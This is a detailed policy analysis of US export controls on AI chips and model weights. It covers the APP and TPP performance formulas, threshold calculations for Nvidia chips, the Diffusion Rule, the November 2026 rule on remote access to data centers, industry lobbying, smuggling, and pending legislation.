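The immediate commercial stakes were modest. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that China bought $780 million of American computers and components in 2004, about 3 percent of such exports. License applications to sell China computer equipment, software and technology totaled $35 million that fiscal year. But some sales never reached the application stage, and Hoydysh argued that companies were thinking 10 or 20 years ahead.

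### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the United States adopted it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula is:

APP = the sum, over all processors, of *W* × *R*

*R* is the processor's highest rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. *W* is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Vector machines were specialized supercomputers that performed better on some important scientific problems, and few companies made them. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", which a vector computer reached at 0.83 trillion operations per second and a computer with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion.

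Officials set the higher limit for ordinary processors partly because of clustering, and BIS acknowledged that Chinese institutions had already built clusters of comparable power from commercial parts. GAO examined the decision in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) but could not find out why officials had chosen 0.75 over the alternatives. Of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under strict conditions since 2002, 28 no longer needed a license.

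APP ignores operations on short, less precise numbers. By 2006 cheap processors performed many such operations for video and sound, and counting them had exaggerated some machines' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. Ignoring them made sense for nuclear simulations, which need precise arithmetic, but AI models mostly need large amounts of imprecise arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, an AI chip from 2023, performs about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which would give it an APP of 0.3 with the ordinary weight. It also performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which APP does not count.

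### The October 2022 test for AI chips

BIS therefore needed another measure when it decided to restrict China's access to AI chips. Entry 3A090, which it created in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied to a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- **Performance:** Its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
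- **Interconnect:** It could exchange data with other chips at a combined rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can usually do half as many operations when the numbers are twice as long. Nvidia's A100, for example, scores 4,992 whether the calculation uses its 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second or its 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

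The interconnect condition reflected how developers train large models. They divide the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow connections sits idle part of the time. The A100 exactly meets the connection threshold of 600 GB/s and exceeds the performance threshold by 4 percent, which suggests that BIS chose both thresholds to cover it.

In the same rule, BIS also addressed clusters by restricting exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. KPMG quotes the rule's definition of a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a room 65 feet square with a ten-foot ceiling. This definition covers the whole installation, unlike MTOPS, but exporters can apply it only if they know what the customer plans to build.

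### The October 2023 test

The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could take a product out of it by making the chip fail one. It made the H800 for China, with the same AI performance as its leading chip, the H100, but with connections slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s.

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to rewrite the entry, explaining that chips below the old limits were still useful for training AI models. BIS had worked "extensively" on the new numbers with its technical advisory committees, which include industry representatives. Some companies complained that they should have had more say before the first rule. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

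The new test dropped interconnect speed and used two measures:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

Performance density = TPP ÷ (area of the chip in square millimeters)

TPP stands for total processing performance. The factor of 2 counts the two operations in each step, a multiplication and an addition, so the result is the same as the 2022 score. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as large by assuming that the chip can skip many zeros, but the rule excludes that doubling. The area includes only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors.

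Export Compliance Daily set out the thresholds when BIS announced them. A data-center chip is in the entry if it fits any row.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those for gaming, are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

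The performance density threshold makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the entry by selling the same silicon in smaller pieces. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives this workaround as the reason for the change. If a company cut an A100 design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so 3A090.a would cover it. Four equal chips would avoid the entry because each would have a TPP of only 1,248, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

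### Four Nvidia chips under both tests

The table applies the tests to Nvidia's published specifications, using the versions of each chip made for large servers.

| | A100 | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 624 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Interconnect (GB/s) | 600 | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Chip area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 | 814 |
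| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| In 3A090 under the 2022 test? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| In 3A090 under the 2023 test? | Yes (a) | Yes (a) | Yes (a) | No |

The H800 had more than three times the performance that the 2022 test allowed for a chip with a fast interconnect. Once BIS dropped interconnect speed from the test, the H800 was as clearly controlled as the H100.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the second test. A chip with the H20's density of 2.9 enters 3A090.b at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 has 2,368, which is 1.3 percent less. It is the same size as the H100 but has only 15 percent of its TPP. Under the density rule, Nvidia could not have offered that performance on a much smaller and cheaper chip, because shrinking the H20 to 740 square millimeters would have raised its density to 3.2 and put it in the entry.

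Regulators have seen companies design products to fall just below a threshold before. Drone makers had a reason to keep payloads below 500 kg, and software companies shipped 40-bit encryption. This is not evasion in the legal sense, because a published threshold defines what companies may sell. But it means that how much a threshold restricts depends on the best product just below it, not the average one.

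### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures arithmetic, but an AI chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory. The H20, the restricted version, has more memory than the usual H100 (96 gigabytes compared with 80) and reads it faster (about 4,000 GB/s compared with about 3,350).

This matters most for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read essentially all of the weights. Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes:

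- **H20:** 70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds per token, or about 57 tokens per second.
- **H100:** 70 ÷ 3,350 = 0.0209 seconds per token, or about 48 tokens per second.

The H20 is therefore about 20 percent faster for a single user, despite having less than a sixth of the TPP. With more than about 44 simultaneous users, the H100 is faster. A chip can read the weights once for many users, but it must do separate arithmetic for each user's token, about 140 billion operations for this model, and the H20 can't do that arithmetic quickly enough to keep up. The estimate ignores the memory that each conversation needs and assumes that both chips reach their advertised speeds.

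Arithmetic speed matters more for training, and the H100 is much stronger there. But developers now often train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers. The model has to generate its answers, so memory speed affects this part of training too.

The 2023 test also does not count interconnect speed. The H20's interconnect runs at 900 GB/s, as fast as the H100's and well above the old limit of 600 GB/s. BIS closed the gap that let the H800 through when it removed interconnect speed from the test, but it also allowed Nvidia to sell China a slower chip that works well in large groups.

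BIS had known about the memory problem in general terms for decades. In 2006 it noted that earlier proposals to include memory or interconnect speed in the computer formula had raised problems of definition and required more confidential data from manufacturers. It responded for AI chips in stages:

- **December 2024:** BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds AI chips, to 3A090 as a separate item. The new paragraph did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 stayed outside the entry.
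- **April 2025:** The government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both, as Nvidia disclosed to investors. This controlled the chip without changing the published thresholds.
- **January 2026:** BIS put a memory figure into its license review policy. Chips for China could get case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, which made room for Nvidia's H200.

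The April 2025 requirement shows why a letter can be more attractive to BIS than a threshold. BIS could describe the chip it wanted to stop by comparing it with a known product, without giving other manufacturers a new number to design around.

### What Chinese developers have done with weaker chips

Better methods reduce the arithmetic needed for a given result, and no hardware measure accounts for this. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) used the public code and documentation of Hunyuan-Large, a language model from the Chinese company Tencent, to show that Tencent had trained it on H20s. Tencent used a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each token, and did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The model matched or beat leading open models of the time on several tests.

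Gupta and colleagues concluded that hardware controls are futile, but their evidence does not support a claim that strong. They showed that a company could train a strong model on permitted chips, but they did not compare the cost with that of using H100s. They also describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, although its TPP is 15 percent of the H100's. Tencent's result was therefore more impressive than they suggested, and probably more expensive.

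The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Its engineers adapted the model to the slow connections between chips by limiting how many groups of chips each token's data could be sent to. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The 2022 interconnect limit therefore hindered training, but skilled programmers could largely work around it.

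Other work relies on Chinese chips, which Nvidia's design choices do not affect. In May 2025 researchers at Huawei reported training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of the company's Ascend processors. That spring Huawei also introduced CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend processors into one system and, like the clusters of the 1990s, makes up for weaker parts by using more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the system could do about two-thirds more arithmetic than Nvidia's leading 72-chip system, while using roughly four times the electricity.

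These results do not clearly show whether the thresholds work. Chinese companies may also have used smuggled chips or rented computers abroad, and Tencent's papers mention A100s and H100s. American developers can use the same efficient methods on better hardware, so the methods alone do not let Chinese companies catch up. A threshold can still raise a competitor's costs even when it does not stop the competitor from building a particular model.

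The effect of a per-chip performance threshold depends on how many chips a competitor can get. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the chip controls assume restricted buyers cannot match better chips by combining weaker ones, but include no way to ensure this. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), about seven H20s equal one H100. Entry 3A090 determined which of these chips Nvidia could sell without a license, but it did not limit how many H20s a customer could buy.

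## Controls on customers and data centers: AI chip policy from 2022 to 2026

Entry 3A090 sorts chips by performance, but after 2022 US officials increasingly based licensing on the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. By November 2026, a data center in France could need a US license because one of its customers was Chinese.

| Date | Step | What decided whether a sale could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
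| August 2022 | Letters to Nvidia and AMD | The named chip and the destination |
| October 2022 | Entry 3A090 | The chip's performance and the destination |
| November 2023 | Headquarters rule | Also the nationality of the buyer's parent company |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Also the amount of computing power already sent to the country |
| April 2025 | Letter on the H20 | The named chip and the destination |
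| January 2026 | New review policy for China | Also sales volume, testing and the buyer's own customers |
| November 2026 | Data center rule | Also who uses the chips over a network |

### Control by letter

BIS controlled AI chips by letter before it had a list entry for them. On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell China or Russia the A100, the forthcoming H100, or any later chip that roughly matched the A100. AMD received a similar notice about its MI250. Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of expected sales that quarter were at risk. BIS issued the public rule six weeks after notifying Nvidia.

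An "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, so officials can act before they have worked out a general definition, and buyers have no time to stockpile. But it binds only the company that receives it, and competitors may not know what it contains.

BIS also used letters to restrict other parts of the supply chain. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed licenses for some customers outside China, including in parts of the Middle East. In November 2024 BIS ordered the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to stop making certain advanced chips for Chinese customers, after one of TSMC's chips turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

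The first general rule about buyers took effect on November 17, 2023. It required a license to sell advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5", which includes China). The rule applied wherever the buyer was located, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the control by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

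### Quotas for most of the world

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license for advanced chips worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* combined this with license exceptions for trusted destinations and a new control on model weights. Countries fell into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** was 18 close partners, whose companies could generally buy chips under a license exception.
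- **Tier 2** was most of the world. Each country had a quota of 790 million TPP, and once sales reached it, BIS would presume denial of further licenses.
- **Tier 3** was the D:5 countries and Macau, where the existing restrictions continued.

The quota was equal to about 49,900 H100s. Unlike the per-chip threshold, it limited how many listed chips a country could buy. A separate exception covered smaller orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each customer, or about 1,700 H100s.

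The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly the whole US chip industry by revenue, criticized the rule for giving India and Luxembourg the same quota. It also said that a single large cloud company could use up a country's quota, so companies had a reason to apply early and ask for more than they needed. Unfinished chips cross several borders during manufacturing and would count against a quota each time. In the association's example, chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million TPP used up 2.7 million TPP of quota across the countries they passed through.

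The double counting was a drafting error that BIS could have fixed. The uniform quota was harder to defend, because the risk that a country will pass chips to China depends little on whether it has bought 50,000 of them.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months and caused confusion about older controls. The rule had absorbed the 2023 headquarters requirement into its worldwide one, so exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing both. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated on May 31, 2026, that the headquarters requirement still applied. The guidance also let legitimate data center operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

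### The H20 and H200 decisions

After the government required a license for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the company announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

The payment's legal basis was uncertain, because the 2018 export control act forbids fees for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payment also weakened the security argument, since giving the US government part of the price does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. Little money was involved at first. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October.

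In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25 percent going to the government. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. BIS put the decision into its regulations in January 2026. Applications for chips below the new performance and memory limits would get case-by-case review, under conditions that an earlier seller of computer chips would have found unfamiliar:

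- **Volume:** Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Supply:** The exporter had to show that the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
- **Remote users:** The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers to keep out unauthorized ones.

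The testing condition also made it easier to collect the money. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so they must be imported to be tested in an American laboratory. The same week, the President imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, so the government did not need to charge a fee or an export tax.

The volume cap allowed much more than the Diffusion Rule's quotas. If Nvidia shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 100,000 to China. Those 100,000 chips would have about twice the total computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland.

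In the rule, BIS relaxed some restrictions but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China and for chips shipped from a third country (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. One possible reason is that officials could more easily apply the volume, testing and payment conditions to direct sales from the United States.

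### Renting instead of buying

All of these controls were written as if a foreign company had to receive a chip, or at least own it, to benefit from it, as it would with a missile or a satellite part. A company can use an AI chip from another continent by sending data and instructions over the internet and getting back a trained model. If a Malaysian company owned the chips and a Chinese developer rented them, no controlled item went to China or to a Chinese company.

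BIS had held since 2009 that providing remote access to computing power was not subject to the EAR. US export controls therefore did not stop data centers from renting chips to customers who could not legally buy them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Chip companies knew about the gap by April 2025, when the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that customers could use AI computing power without having the hardware, by means that "fall outside semiconductor companies' ability to control". The statement was accurate, and it suggested that regulators should look to cloud companies next.

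### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any foreign country if the exporter knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is based in a D:5 country or Macau, or has a parent company there. BIS reviews applications case by case.

The rule attaches a condition to the chips, which remain under US jurisdiction after they leave the country, rather than redefining renting as an export. A data center that bought its chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one needs a license for that change of use, even though the chips do not move. The obligation falls on whoever has the chips, including a company that had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote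 Access* (2026). The law firm also points out that there is no minimum for US content. A covered chip stays under control inside a foreign-made server, as satellite parts do under the "see-through" rule.

BIS treats more than 12 million aggregate TPP as "significant", a threshold that 758 H100s would exceed. It applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single system. DeepSeek's V3 model took less than two months to train on chips with about 32 million TPP in total. A developer renting just under the limit would need 2.7 times as long, roughly five months, if it worked as efficiently, so the threshold would slow such a project but not rule it out.

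A customer could also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected companies. This would be of limited use for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but would work much better for running a finished model, since each site could process requests separately.

**The exemption for recommender systems.** The license requirement does not apply to the systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a security threat. But the same chips can later be used to train a language model, so the data center must know what its customer is running to apply the exemption correctly.

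Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add others. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption covers only this country-based requirement, so an American cloud company in Singapore still needs a license to provide significant computing power to a Chinese customer.

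The table applies the main provisions to H100s.

| Situation | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys chips for a data center in Malaysia | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company sends chips to its own data center there, for local customers | No, but reports are required |
| The American company then rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer | Yes: 15.8 million TPP |
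| A French data center rents 1,000 to the same developer | Yes |
| The French data center rents it only 500 | No: 7.9 million TPP |
| The French data center rents 1,000 to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No |
| A Chinese company's German subsidiary buys ten | Yes, because of the parent company |

The rule does not appear to restrict what a Chinese company rents from a data center in Virginia. It covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips installed in the United States may involve none of these. Other rules about customers and uses may still apply.

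The rule also tightened a presumption from January 2025. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made manufacturers treat certain logic chips made with 16/14-nanometer or more advanced processes as AI chips for data centers unless they could show otherwise. BIS wanted to stop designers from describing an AI chip as something harmless, as may have happened with the chip TSMC made for Huawei.

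A manufacturer could overcome the presumption in three ways: BIS had approved or authorized the designer, the manufacturer confirmed that the finished chip had few enough transistors (normally fewer than 30 billion), or an approved packaging company confirmed this. The November rule leaves only the first way for designers that are located in, or have a parent company in, the five added countries or several groups of countries of concern, including China and Russia.

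The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that closing the two routes is aimed at Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that might split a design into smaller chips to stay under the transistor limit. Small designers without BIS approval were the main users of these routes, so honest startups in Singapore will lose them too. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean.

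BIS formally ended the Diffusion Rule by removing its tiers, its quotas, most of the related license exceptions and the entry for model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for sending chips abroad for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule covering chips made abroad with US technology.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so a Malaysian data center company faces more restrictions now than it did in October 2026. Gayed (2026) describes the result as a large deregulation in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article that promotes Nvidia as an investment. That description is true compared with the rule as written.

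### An unusual way to write a rule

The November rule took effect before the public could comment, as the 2018 act allows. Data centers already providing significant computing power to covered customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Comments are due by January 19, so BIS will have less than a month to consider them before the license deadline.

According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Companies usually deal with BIS's licensing staff and technical advisory committees, who may therefore have had less influence than in 2023.

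The rule was probably in preparation before the scandal at Nvidia, though the scandal may have brought forward its release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule appeared, after reports about his personal conduct. The reports included a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia's products to China. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as "long-awaited" several days before it appeared, and a 132-page rule is unlikely to have been written in a week.

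### What the associations asked for

Trade associations began objecting to the Diffusion Rule before BIS published it. On December 20, 2024, TechNet, CCIA, the Information Technology Industry Council, the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the Software & Information Industry Association wrote to the White House. The letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), argued that country quotas would push customers toward Chinese suppliers. It also argued that an exporter would need its competitors' sales figures to know whether a country had reached its quota. The later version of the rule had BIS track the total, which at least partly met this objection.

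On January 13, 2025, the day the government released the rule, six groups asked President Biden to stop issuing rules in his last days in office. The groups, which included the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and chip industry groups, complained in NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025) that BIS had not consulted companies or gathered data. BIS still published the chip factory rule three days later.

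The associations were more specific once the Trump administration was deciding which parts of the rule to keep. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in March. Unlike the December letter, this one asked the government to keep parts of the rule, including two license exceptions, and recommended basing controls on countries instead of end uses. The Semiconductor Industry Association submitted the comments on quotas and double counting in April.

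| Request | Made by | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No country quotas | Five groups; Semiconductor Industry Association | BIS adopted quotas, never enforced them and then removed them |
| Consultation before new rules | Five groups; six groups | Not granted in January 2025; the November 2026 rule also took effect before comments |
| No last-minute rules from the Biden administration | Six groups | Refused |
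| Controls based on countries, not end uses | TechNet | Mixed: licenses for five countries, but also a worldwide end-use control |
| Keep the exceptions for Tier 1 buyers and for manufacturing | TechNet | BIS removed the first and kept the second |
| Use existing country groups | Semiconductor Industry Association | Mostly granted, with a separate list of five |
| Better monitoring of where chips go | TechNet | Customer checks for data centers and reports on US-owned sites in the five countries |

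The losses in this table are easier to interpret than the gains. Industry wanted the quotas removed, and they were, but several foreign governments wanted this too, and the new administration had its own reasons to discard its predecessor's rule. Losing the Tier 1 exception did TechNet's members little harm, because the worldwide license requirement that made the exception necessary was removed too.

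Industry associations have not yet filed most of their formal responses to the November rule. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising concerns through them, and expects the 12 million threshold and the definition of linked data centers to be important subjects. In 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the 26.9 million TPP limit for small orders would soon be out of date, because the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years. The new threshold is less than half as high. If ordinary customers need more computing power over time, the threshold will cover more ordinary business each year, as the MTOPS limits did.

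### Smuggling and the case for stricter control

Supporters of stricter control argue that the United States' clearest lead in AI development is in advanced chips, and that existing rules have let too many of them reach Chinese developers. There is strong evidence of smuggling, but its scale is uncertain. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is a better reason to improve monitoring than to set any particular limit on sales.

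The Megaspeed case could be larger. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. Investigators have not publicly established how many did. On December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate hearing that Nvidia had complied with export rules, but acknowledged that he now believes people are smuggling computers with its chips.

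Unlike smuggling, renting chips was legal, so even perfect customs enforcement would not have stopped a Chinese developer from renting chips located in Malaysia. Ending such rentals may make smuggled chips more valuable, so the November rule could increase the need for enforcement at the border.

The industry's main reply is that restrictions help Chinese suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed to Alibaba's and Huawei's expansion of cloud services abroad. This expansion shows that competitors exist, but not that US rules brought them customers. The association also asked for a "verifiable assessment" of whether foreign products were comparable and available in sufficient quantity. That would be a better test than the encryption surveys of the 1990s, which counted the products on offer but not how many units buyers could get.

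Both sides agree that BIS needs more capacity. The five associations doubted in 2024 that it could run a worldwide licensing system, and TechNet asked that it have enough resources for enforcement. Under the November rule, BIS must find out who is using chips inside foreign data centers, which is harder than inspecting shipments.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. The November rule makes the bill less urgent but does not replace it. The rule covers rented chips by attaching a condition to their export, and a company could argue in court that this goes beyond what the 2018 act allows. A statute would settle that question and could also cover chips that never leave the United States.

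Other proposals in this Congress would restrict sales more directly. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer products to American customers before selling them to China, an idea the January 2026 review policy partly adopted. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can with arms sales.

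Supporters have tried to attach such measures to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress used in 1998 to move satellites to the Munitions List. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its 2025 version, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

The same contest is under way over the defense bill for 2027. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November, former Republican congressman Tiahrt urged members to leave chip provisions out to avoid harming the American industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott endorsed a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott chairs the Banking Committee,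 which handles export controls in the Senate, so his endorsement removes one likely obstacle. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

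## A list entry for model weights: what it covered and why it was withdrawn

Chip controls are meant to keep rivals from training powerful AI models. In January 2025 BIS also tried to control finished models by creating an entry for their weights, ECCN 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. No company ever had to comply with the entry. It was the first US list entry for model weights, though an earlier entry covered AI software.

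### The geospatial software control of 2020

The 2018 export control act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that mattered to national security and were not yet controlled. That November, BIS asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI. A field is too vague to be a list entry, because exporters need a description they can compare with a product. The control that followed in January 2020 covered one narrow kind of program. The law firm White & Case (2020) presented it as the first control on an emerging technology.

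The definition quoted in Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020) covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model often used for images, to analyze satellite pictures and similar data automatically. The software also had to have every feature on a list, including a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles and houses, so a program that did the same work through typed commands was not covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule (2020) required a license to export the software to any country except Canada.

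BIS numbered the entry 0D521, in the temporary series for items that no other entry describes. An item stays in that series for one year. BIS can extend the period if the government has proposed the control to other countries, according to Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020). Without an extension or a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99.

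BIS extended the control in January 2021 (Thompson Hine, *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software*, 2021) and again in January 2022. The rules allow only two ordinary extensions (Export Compliance Daily, 2022), so from January 2023 the software could stay in the series only if the head of BIS found that a further extension served national security or foreign policy.

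Defining software by its task worked for a specialized program but does not suit a general-purpose model that can analyze images, write code and summarize contracts. For these models, BIS returned to a threshold, but based it on the computation used to train the model instead of the model's performance.

### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters", or weights, of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". President Biden's October 2023 executive order had set the same threshold for models that developers had to report to the government.

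BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish the architecture, or others can work it out, but an architecture without trained weights produces meaningless output. Anyone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping people make weapons.

In the entry's number, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (technical information). BIS could have classified weights as software instead. Its choice affected AI companies' own staff because the deemed-export rule, which covers releases to foreign nationals inside the United States, applies to technology but not to object code. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, so BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or its 18 close partners.

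Exporters needed a license to send the weights to any other country. BIS would apply a presumption of denial unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or a partner country. Companies from those countries could use a license exception to store weights in secure facilities almost anywhere, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo.

The entry also covered models trained abroad. If a French company trained a large enough model in France on controlled chips, the model's weights came under US jurisdiction. BIS treated the data center as a factory and the weights as its product, an idea taken from the rules for foreign goods made with American equipment. The weights remained under US jurisdiction even if the model was trained further on uncontrolled chips.

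AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the rule text, including its security conditions. The server area could not have windows. The site needed a continuous guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

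Another condition covered any connection fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months. Such a connection had to be a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for sending questions and receiving answers. Extracting a model with 400 billion 8-bit weights (400 gigabytes) in six months requires about 25 kilobytes per second. A service answering 125 people at once, at 50 tokens per second each and four bytes per token, sends data at that rate, so the condition would have applied to almost any commercial service.

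### One model just below the line and one just above

The entry's technical notes explain how to count operations. In the simplest kind of model, processing one piece of training data takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes another four. The total is therefore:

Training operations = 6 × (number of weights) × (pieces of training data)

Suppose a US company trains a model with 400 billion weights on 41 trillion tokens of text and keeps the weights private. Training would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.1 × 10¹³), or 9.84 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. One trillion more tokens would put the model over it. Either version would take about four months to train on 25,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their advertised 16-bit speed.

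| Version of the model | Operations counted | In 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| 41 trillion tokens | 9.84 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 42 trillion tokens | 1.008 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 41 trillion, then fine-tuning with 2 × 10²⁴ operations | 1.004 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 41 trillion, 15 percent written by a private model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train | At least 1.18 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 41 trillion, 15 percent written by an open-weight model with 70 billion weights | About 9.93 × 10²⁵ | No |
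| 42 trillion, with the weights published | 1.008 × 10²⁶ | No |

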